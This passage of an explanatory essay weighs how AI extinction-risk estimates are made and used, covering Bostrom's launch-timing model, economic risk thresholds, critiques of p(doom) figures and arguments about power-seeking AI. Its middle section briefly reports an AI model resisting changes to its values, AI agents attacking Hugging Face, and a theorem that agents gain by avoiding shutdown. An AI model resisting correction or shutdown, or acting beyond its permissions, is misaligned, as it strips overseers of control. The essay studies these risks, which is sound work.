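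Delay also prolongs dangers that superintelligence might remove, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these against the risk from AI. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work removes more risk than the other dangers add. Suppose safety work cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year, and other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year. If a successful launch would end those dangers, humanity should wait until the risk from AI has fallen to about 1 percent. If the other dangers were five times as great, it should wait only until the risk from AI has fallen to about 4.5 percent. Binder was surprised that a risk of a few percent could so easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

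### Bostrom's argument about lives

Ordinary deaths are a much greater harm from delay than rare disasters. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that cured disease and aging could save many of those still alive when it arrived. Kokotajlo describes even Plan A as "playing Russian roulette with everyone." Bostrom thinks risky surgery for a fatal disease is a better comparison, because the patient will die without the operation.

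Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are alive now. Without superintelligence, he assumes they will live another 40 years on average. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that everyone will have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. When the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people more years on average if the risk of extinction, *x*, satisfies

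(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so *x* can be as high as 97 percent. The limit depends heavily on the cure for aging. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, it would be 33 percent.

People can also wait for a safer launch. In Bostrom's timing model, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

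(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

At that point, waiting another month would cost as many years of life through ordinary deaths as it would save through a safer launch. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent of its current value each year, it reaches the launch point, about 19 percent, after nine years. The same formula gives these results for other cases:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk is | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
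|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

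Changing the values in the model moves these dates, but the pattern remains. If people care 3 percent less about each successive year, the nine-year wait becomes 11 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the wait falls to just under seven years.

Bostrom then allows the speed of safety work to vary. He expects it to be fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means moving quickly toward AGI and then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years. In some versions of the model, it is best to speed up before the pause.

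A race makes that final pause difficult. The simplest way to pause is for the leader to spend its lead on safety, but Bostrom notes that the leading companies are only a few months apart. His advice to move quickly is therefore much riskier if nobody can pause at the end.

Bostrom's model can even favor Plan A. Suppose the plan delays superintelligence by ten years and leaves a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. On Bostrom's assumptions, people alive today would live another 936 years on average. Launching ten years earlier would be better only if the risk of doing so were below 33 percent, and Kokotajlo thinks it is above 50 percent. Bostrom and Kokotajlo could disagree about whether to slow down even if both cared only about people alive now, because they expect different amounts of danger or different rates of progress in safety.

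### Objections to Bostrom's model

The most common objection is that the model leaves out everyone who would be born later. For someone who cares about future generations, a ten-year delay is worth accepting for a modest reduction in the risk of extinction. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best from that point of view. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse the paper's narrower view "all-things-considered."

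The model also overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. It uses a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, a year. The actual rate is less than 0.8 percent, or about 62 million people a year, because most people alive today are not yet old. Their death rate will rise as they age, perhaps to about 1 percent after a decade or two. Putting 1 percent into Bostrom's formula lengthens the nine-year wait to 17 years. His case against long delays is therefore weaker than the table suggests, even for someone who accepts his values.

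Many people would also deny that 1,400 years of life are worth 35 times as much as 40 years. Bostrom acknowledges that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. When he gives later years somewhat less value, the best waiting times become longer, but not dramatically.

Medical progress without superintelligence would reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom says a 50-year delay might make sense if people could expect aging to slow by 90 percent within five years, but he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. Plan A could bring medical progress before superintelligence, because AI as good as the best human experts works on medicine in the 2030s. Astral Codex Ten imagines this AI curing cancer by 2035, five years before superintelligence.

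The risk in Bostrom's model covers only extinction. A future in which AI took permanent control but kept people healthy for centuries would count as a success, unless one gave those years a lower value. Someone who also wants to avoid permanent disempowerment therefore has more reason to wait than the model implies.

The elderly and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, while a healthy child has time to wait decades for a safer one. But people's views don't always follow their interests as Bostrom calculates them. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, writing at 58 in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's support for acceleration "abhorrent," partly because he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

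Bostrom does not claim that his models settle what governments should do. The models assume a single decision-maker who can choose the launch date, but real companies and governments have different aims and only partial control.

### When every path looks deadly

Some people give high estimates whatever happens. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan put the chance of extinction or loss of human control at 98 percent if the major labs kept advancing as they have so far. The commenter also gave a 95 percent chance of extinction within three years if only Washington and Beijing had an extremely efficient method of building superintelligence. By these figures, keeping the method from everyone else would reduce the risk by at most a few points.

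That is consistent if the commenter thinks nobody can align superintelligence with present methods. The commenter still wants restrictions on research, because a delay leaves more time for some unforeseen rescue. On this view, comparing racing with racing more carefully leaves out the important choice of whether to build superintelligence at all with methods like today's.

It helps to ask such a person which path, if any, would bring their estimate below 50 percent. According to Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want an indefinite ban, but seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after genetically engineered geniuses have worked on the problem. They could therefore regard a ten-year delay as nearly hopeless and a much longer one as worthwhile.

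A high overall estimate also limits what someone can consistently believe about a slower path. A person whose overall estimate is 90 percent, and who puts the risk on a slower path at 15 percent, can give that path at most about a 12 percent chance of happening. If the chance were higher, the total would be below 90 percent even if a race were certain to end in catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy's overall estimate is 99.99 percent, so if he gave a slower path just a 1 percent chance, he would have to put the risk on that path at 99 percent or more.

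## Whether any figure can be justified, and how exact it must be

A person's probability estimates can be consistent with one another without having any evidence behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no published probability of human extinction from AI has evidence behind it. They don't object to such forecasts as research, but they object to governments using them, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons. A company barred from releasing its model could fairly object that someone's intuitive estimate of 10 percent doesn't justify the ban.

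Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways to convince a skeptic that a probability is right, and they think all three fail for AI. Induction starts from how often similar things have happened, as when an insurer looks at past accidents. Deduction starts from a theory. Estimates of the risk from asteroids use both, since astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts and physicists can calculate how large an impact would have to be to ruin the world's harvests. Without either, the only way left is to trust the judgment of someone with a good record.

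### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases whose frequency is used as a starting estimate for a new case. Even car insurers have no single correct class, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a different choice might change a driver's estimated risk by 20 percent. For AI, the choice matters far more, as these rough examples show:

| Reference class | Record | Estimated risk of extinction |
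|---|---|---|
| Mammal species | They typically last about a million years | 0.01% per century |
| Major new technologies | None of, say, 20 wiped out humanity | 4.5% |
| Other human species, after *Homo sapiens* spread | Neanderthals, Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis* all died out | 80% |

The last two estimates use Laplace's rule, which gives a probability of (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2) for an event that has happened in *k* of *n* cases.

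Each class has an obvious flaw. No mammal species before ours built machines that might replace it. If a technology had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to count it, so the record would show no such extinction however dangerous technology was. Scientists also disagree about how much our ancestors contributed to the extinction of the other human species. Counting deaths from AI so far wouldn't help either. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, expects that such a count would give a very low risk of extinction, but only for the AI that exists now.

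Forecasters reply that nearly every event looks unique until someone divides it into parts. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, gives the example of Greece leaving the euro. No country had done that, but countries had withdrawn from international agreements and abandoned currencies. Similarly, the record of arms treaties provides some evidence of how long an agreement to slow AI would last, and the record of industrial accidents provides some evidence of how companies treat warnings. But no class of past events shows whether people could control a superintelligence, and the total probability depends most on that.

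Theory can also rule out some combinations of beliefs, though it can't supply the missing probability. For example, it rules out a 99.99 percent overall risk of catastrophe together with a good chance of a safe, slower path.

### Whether anyone can show skill with rare events

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use forecasters' track records, however good, to decide whom to believe, because ordinary scoring hardly penalizes people who exaggerate tiny risks.

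In one thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1 percent. The two answer different questions, and the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. Showing reliably that the other forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

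Those numbers are so large partly because few of the questions are about rare events. If both people answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1 percent, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the first rule. Someone who gives 1 percent to each of 1,000 one-in-a-million events expects about ten of them to happen, but will almost certainly see none. Organizers could therefore test whether forecasters exaggerate rare dangers.

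Passing the test would not show that a forecaster understands superintelligence, because someone could be excellent at predicting dam failures and have no insight into AI. The lack of similar cases is a more serious problem for forecasters than the scoring.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes estimates up, because some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on a forecast of zero if the event happens. But an honest forecaster should also avoid zero. Someone who thinks 0.01 percent and 2 percent are equally likely to be right gets the best expected score by reporting their average, about 1 percent.

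### Declining to give a number

A government that refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a policy would cost $34 billion and reduce the risk that AI kills all 340 million Americans by a tenth. At $10 million a life, a typical figure in American cost-benefit analysis, the policy is worth its price if the risk is above

$34 billion ÷ (0.1 × 340 million × $10 million) = 0.0001

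A government that rejected the policy would be acting as if the risk were below 1 in 10,000, or as if the policy wouldn't work. The figure would be unstated, so nobody could challenge it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, makes the related point that stated probabilities let people track who has been right about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for forecasts of AI's progress and its economic effects.

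The essay argues that the burden of proof is unequal because people who want to restrict AI must justify their high estimates. It therefore examines reasons why estimates might be too high and sets aside reasons why they might be too low. That is a reasonable rule about who has to persuade whom, but it doesn't make the risk small. Developers who build superintelligence would impose a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it, and those people could ask for a justification too.

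Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. One reader asked how anyone could know this if the risk is too uncertain to estimate. One can sometimes know the direction of an effect without knowing its size, but that requires an argument, which Narayanan and Kapoor left for later essays. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader suggested that the policies should also have to help if the risk is high.

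The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change society over decades. It recommends that governments concentrate on resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm, rather than on keeping powerful AI in few hands. This is sensible advice for most dangers, but it gives little protection against extinction, from which there is no recovery.

### Motives for high and low figures

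The week after Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at over 10 percent, the journalist Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign." She was right that nobody had measured it, but she changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030," which makes the claim much stronger. She added that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. But anyone alive to check would find that every such prediction had failed, however large the risk had been, so this record doesn't show that the risk is small.

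Shendruk suspects that somebody benefits when AI insiders talk about extinction, because the public then worries less about scams, deepfakes and other present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made a similar complaint, and the journal later printed a reply. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) recounts the history of that reply. Talk of extinction may well draw attention away from other problems. That would be a reason to discuss those problems more, but it would not change how likely extinction is.

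Group pressure can also raise estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* describes the appeal of a cause that "would give objective significance to my life." It also blames the habit of writing probabilities as percentages with only a few digits, which makes a figure with many zeros after the decimal point look absurd even when it is right.

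Other motives push estimates down. Gowers admits that he avoided reading about extinction risk because he feared it would leave him with moral responsibilities he didn't want. People who build AI for a living have a stronger reason to ignore its risks, as NASA's managers had to ignore the risks of their own program.

A figure is weaker evidence when the person giving it has a motive to do so, though it may still be right. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that an executive would warn of extinction if the danger were serious, and a 50 percent chance if it weren't. The warning multiplies the odds of serious danger by only 1.2, so a listener who began at 10 percent should move to just under 12 percent. The executive's reasons could justify a bigger change, because listeners can check them.

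### A missing premise

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the main reason people give for high estimates, which is that power helps with almost any goal. He separates three claims:

1. Power would help AI systems to achieve many different goals.
2. Many AI systems would therefore pursue power.
3. Many would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

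High estimates depend on the last claim, but many arguments support only the claim that power is useful. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

Researchers have many examples of AI learning the wrong goal. In one experiment, an AI trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake. Thorstad replies that such systems were very simple, while language models understand what people mean. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence trying to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and explained why.

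An AI's good answers in conversation are weak evidence of how it will act. OpenAI's later agents attacked Hugging Face, and in an experiment cited in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), Anthropic's model Claude resisted changes to its values. These cases show that an AI can understand instructions and still behave badly, but both fall far short of an attempt to rule the world.

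Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that, under most ways of assigning values to outcomes, an agent does best by keeping its options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that training doesn't pick values at random. There are many ways to harm an old lady at a crossing and few ways to help her, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. This is a strong objection to treating the theorem as a forecast. So the chance that AI will seek power depends on how well training works, and people disagree about that as much as ever.

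Thorstad doesn't offer a probability. Someone he convinced might lower two of Carlsmith's six estimates, cutting the chance that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones from 40 to 10 percent, and the chance that deployed systems cause great damage by seeking power from 65 to 20 percent. The overall estimate would fall from 5.1 to 0.4 percent. It shouldn't fall to zero, because the conclusion could be true even if a popular argument for it fails.

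### Mistakes in the argument itself

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for this. When experts calculate a risk, their figure is correct only if their argument is sound. The full probability of a catastrophe is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe given a flawed argument) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million, but has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 percent if it were. The total is

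0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000011

or about eleven in a million. Ten of those eleven come from the possibility of a mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would achieve almost nothing.

Mistakes are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors. An argument can fail in its general theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the arithmetic. If the theory has a 99 percent chance of being adequate, the model a 95 percent chance given an adequate theory, and the arithmetic a 99.9 percent chance given both, the chance of at least one failure is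 about 6 percent.

Very small figures deserve suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist discussing the safety of particle colliders spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that sure of a chain of reasoning. A second, independent argument helps a great deal, because if each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Repeating the same method with a new team helps less, since the team may make the same mistake.

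Near-certain estimates need the same correction. The table assumes a 10 percent chance that an argument is flawed and a 5 percent risk of catastrophe if it is.

| Risk according to the argument | Corrected risk |
|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 99.99% | 90.5% |

The lowest figure rises 5,000-fold, while the middle one hardly changes. The highest falls by less than a tenth, but that raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 0.01 percent to 9.5 percent.

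Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of catastrophe at 99.99 percent. If the risk would still be 50 percent even if his reasoning were wrong, he would have to be at least 99.98 percent sure of that reasoning to justify his estimate. Yann LeCun put the probability at under 0.01 percent. If the risk would be 5 percent if his reasoning were wrong, he would have to be at least 99.8 percent sure of it. It is hard to see how anyone could be that confident in an argument about machines that don't exist yet.

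Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the chance of an unknown flaw is itself a guess. Even a rough guess is enough to cast doubt on estimates near 0 or 100 percent, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 3 and 30 percent.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Someone who can't choose a single probability could give a range, such as 1 to 50 percent. If a ticket paid a dollar in the event of a catastrophe, this person would buy it for less than 1 cent, sell it for more than 50 cents, and have no opinion about prices in between. Evidence still changes the range. A warning sign that doubles the odds turns 1 to 50 percent into about 2 to 67 percent.

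Someone who starts with a range of 0 to 100 percent, which may sound like the most modest answer, can never narrow it, because no evidence can change a probability of exactly 0 or 100 percent. Choosing 50 percent isn't neutral either. Growiec and Prettner calculate the chance of doom for someone who gives a 50 percent probability to each of four things: that AI able to do all valuable work arrives, that it takes over, that it has the wrong goals, and that, if its goals are right at first, it can't be corrected later. They get 19 percent, and a different list of steps would have given a different result.

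Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes two numbers in place of a probability. "Belief" is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. "Plausibility" is what remains after subtracting from 1 the strength of the evidence that it won't. Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because all three hidden faces might also have stars. If you guessed from the faces you had seen, you would give a probability of 1/3.

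Two experts who both put the probability of catastrophe at 25 percent may mean very different things. One might have evidence worth 25 percent for catastrophe and 75 percent against it. The other might have evidence worth 0.1 percent for it and 0.3 percent against, and be ignorant about the remaining 99.6 percent. The first expert has little left to learn, but research could change the second expert's mind completely. Lohn suggests that policymakers ask every expert how strong the evidence is on each side, which would reveal this difference with almost no extra effort.

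These methods describe ignorance better than a single number does, but they give less guidance to someone who has to act. The second expert's Belief of 0.1 percent and Plausibility of 99.7 percent could support almost any policy. Planning for the worst figure in the range would mean treating every poorly understood danger as nearly certain. It is safer to check whether the best decision is the same across the whole range. If it is, nobody needs a more exact figure.

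### Limits for aircraft and reactors

A risk researcher writing on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's website recommends starting with the decision and working out what probability of catastrophe would change it. Regulators already set such thresholds for other technologies.

Under American and European rules, any single failure that could destroy an airliner should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. Regulators set this limit by aiming for a total of one in 10 million per hour and assuming about a hundred such possible failures. At that total rate, a passenger would have to spend more than 11 years in the air to run a 1 percent risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for severe damage to a reactor's core, which doesn't necessarily kill anyone. A reactor at that benchmark would take a century to reach a 1 percent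 risk of such damage.

By these standards, a 1 percent risk of extinction is far too high. But regulators set these limits for machines with fairly modest benefits, and chose levels that engineers could meet. Supporters of superintelligence think it could make everyone rich and cure most diseases. A risk limit for superintelligence should depend on how much those benefits are worth.

### Growth against extinction

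The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper that a journal published in 2024, calculates how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. In his simplest example, each year of using advanced AI raises incomes by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of killing everyone. People should keep using it until

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

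The right-hand side is 10. Americans behave as if a year of life were worth about $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 a year, so the left-hand side is currently about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need for extra money.

How long people should use the AI depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of income improves life by the same amount. If it is 2, each doubling improves life half as much as the one before. With *γ* at 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and carries a 33 percent total risk of catastrophe. With *γ* at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and the total risk is about 4 percent.

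If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the right-hand side is 5, which is already below 6, so people should never start. The difference between 1 and 2 percent can therefore matter a great deal in this model.

Jones also considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or succeeds. The table shows the highest acceptable risk.

| What successful AI brings | *γ* = 1.01 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
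|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite income at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite income at once and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2, even infinite income adds little to the value of life. On Jones's scale, where death is worth 0, a year of life for an average American is now worth 6, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. The most anyone should risk for that gain is a 1/7, or 14 percent, chance of death. Ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the same gain, which lowers the limit to 7.1 percent.

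The value of longer life doesn't diminish in the same way. In the model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people can weigh those extra years directly against the years they might lose. This is also why Nick Bostrom's calculations, which count years of life, can favor large gambles.

The model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many would disagree, since only extinction prevents all future generations, and would accept less risk. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added that option, but in 2025 he reported an error in his code. In the corrected version, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

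### A much stricter limit

Growiec and Prettner do a similar calculation and reach a much lower figure. If AI brings growth of 30 percent a year, people discount the future by 3 percent a year, and *γ* is 1.5, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 0.28 percent. One passage in their paper misplaces the decimal point and gives 0.0028 percent, which is a hundred times too low. With *γ* at 1 the limit is 45 percent, and with *γ* at 2 it is about 0.001 percent.

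Their result differs from Jones's mostly because they assume life is already much better. Their tables imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum needed to stay alive. With *γ* at 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 times yearly consumption, where Jones uses 6. Using 6 in their formula raises the limit from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Their recommendation not to build such AI unless it is almost perfectly safe therefore depends heavily on how good they assume life is today, which is unrelated to AI.

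Growiec and Prettner also ask how much people should pay to remove the risk. With *γ* at 1, it would be worth giving up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Because the economy in the example grows by 30 percent a year, this would put consumption only about seven years behind where it would otherwise be. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That conclusion is much more robust than their limit of 0.28 percent, because current spending is so close to zero that even a far smaller willingness to pay would justify an increase.

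### Decisions at 1 percent and at 50 percent

Whether to go ahead with a risky superintelligence can depend as much on the limit as on the estimate:

| Basis for the limit | Highest acceptable risk | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner, *γ* = 1.5 | 0.28% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Jones, *γ* = 3, growth of 10% | 1.9% | Go ahead | Refuse |
| Jones, *γ* = 2, growth of 10% and half the death rate | 29% | Go ahead | Refuse |
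| Jones, *γ* = 1.01, infinite income | 93% | Go ahead | Go ahead |

Two people who agree that the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent may still disagree about whether to build superintelligence. Two others may both refuse to build it even though one puts the risk at 1 percent and the other at 50 percent.

Cheap precautions are easier to agree on because, if they work, they make sense whether the probability of catastrophe is 1 percent or 50 percent. They include protecting models from theft, reporting serious incidents, letting outsiders test new systems and paying for alignment research. *The basic argument for AI safety* holds that even a 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive calls for urgent investigation and precautions. Someone who thinks the true figure is one in a billion could still object, but would need an argument reliable enough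 to pass Ord's test.

The estimate matters when deciding whether to take measures with serious drawbacks. In Bostrom's model, a nine-year wait is justified if the risk starts at 50 percent, but no wait is justified if it starts at 1 percent. The estimate also matters for measures that are themselves dangerous, such as bombing a rival's data centers or giving governments sweeping powers to inspect computers. A leader might accept those dangers to escape a 50 percent risk, but accepting them to escape a 1 percent risk would be reckless.

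A higher estimate doesn't always make prevention more valuable. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) describes an article in which Thorstad challenged the assumption that it does. If humanity faces a 20 percent risk of extinction every century, forever, it can expect to survive four more centuries, and removing this century's risk would raise that to five. If the risk were 2 percent, removing it for this century would also add one expected century, from 49 to 50.

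The result changes if the danger is concentrated in one period, as many people expect with superintelligence. Suppose the risk is 0.1 percent in every century after this one. Removing this century's risk then adds 200 centuries to humanity's expected future if that risk is 20 percent, but only 20 centuries if it is 2 percent. A high estimate therefore strengthens the case for prevention only if humanity would be fairly safe afterward.

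A person can act on the risk without settling on a figure, as Gowers did in the fall of 2026 when he agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, founded by Jacob Tsimerman. Gowers said he wanted more people to study the question because he wasn't an expert and didn't know how worried he ought to be.

In his October essay he sorts arguments into layers. The bottom layer holds the objections people think of first, the next holds the usual replies, and so on. When he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2025, his main objection was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He now places that objection in the bottom layer. He is still too uncertain to argue for a particular position, but he thinks that anyone who dismisses the risk with such objections should at least have an answer to the standard replies.

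He needed only a very rough estimate to decide whether to join the panel. A mathematician gives up almost nothing by offering advice, compared with even a small chance of helping to prevent extinction, so joining makes sense at either a 1 percent or a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. But to decide whether to support a ten-year halt to AI development, he would need some idea of how much the halt would reduce the risk and what people would lose by waiting.
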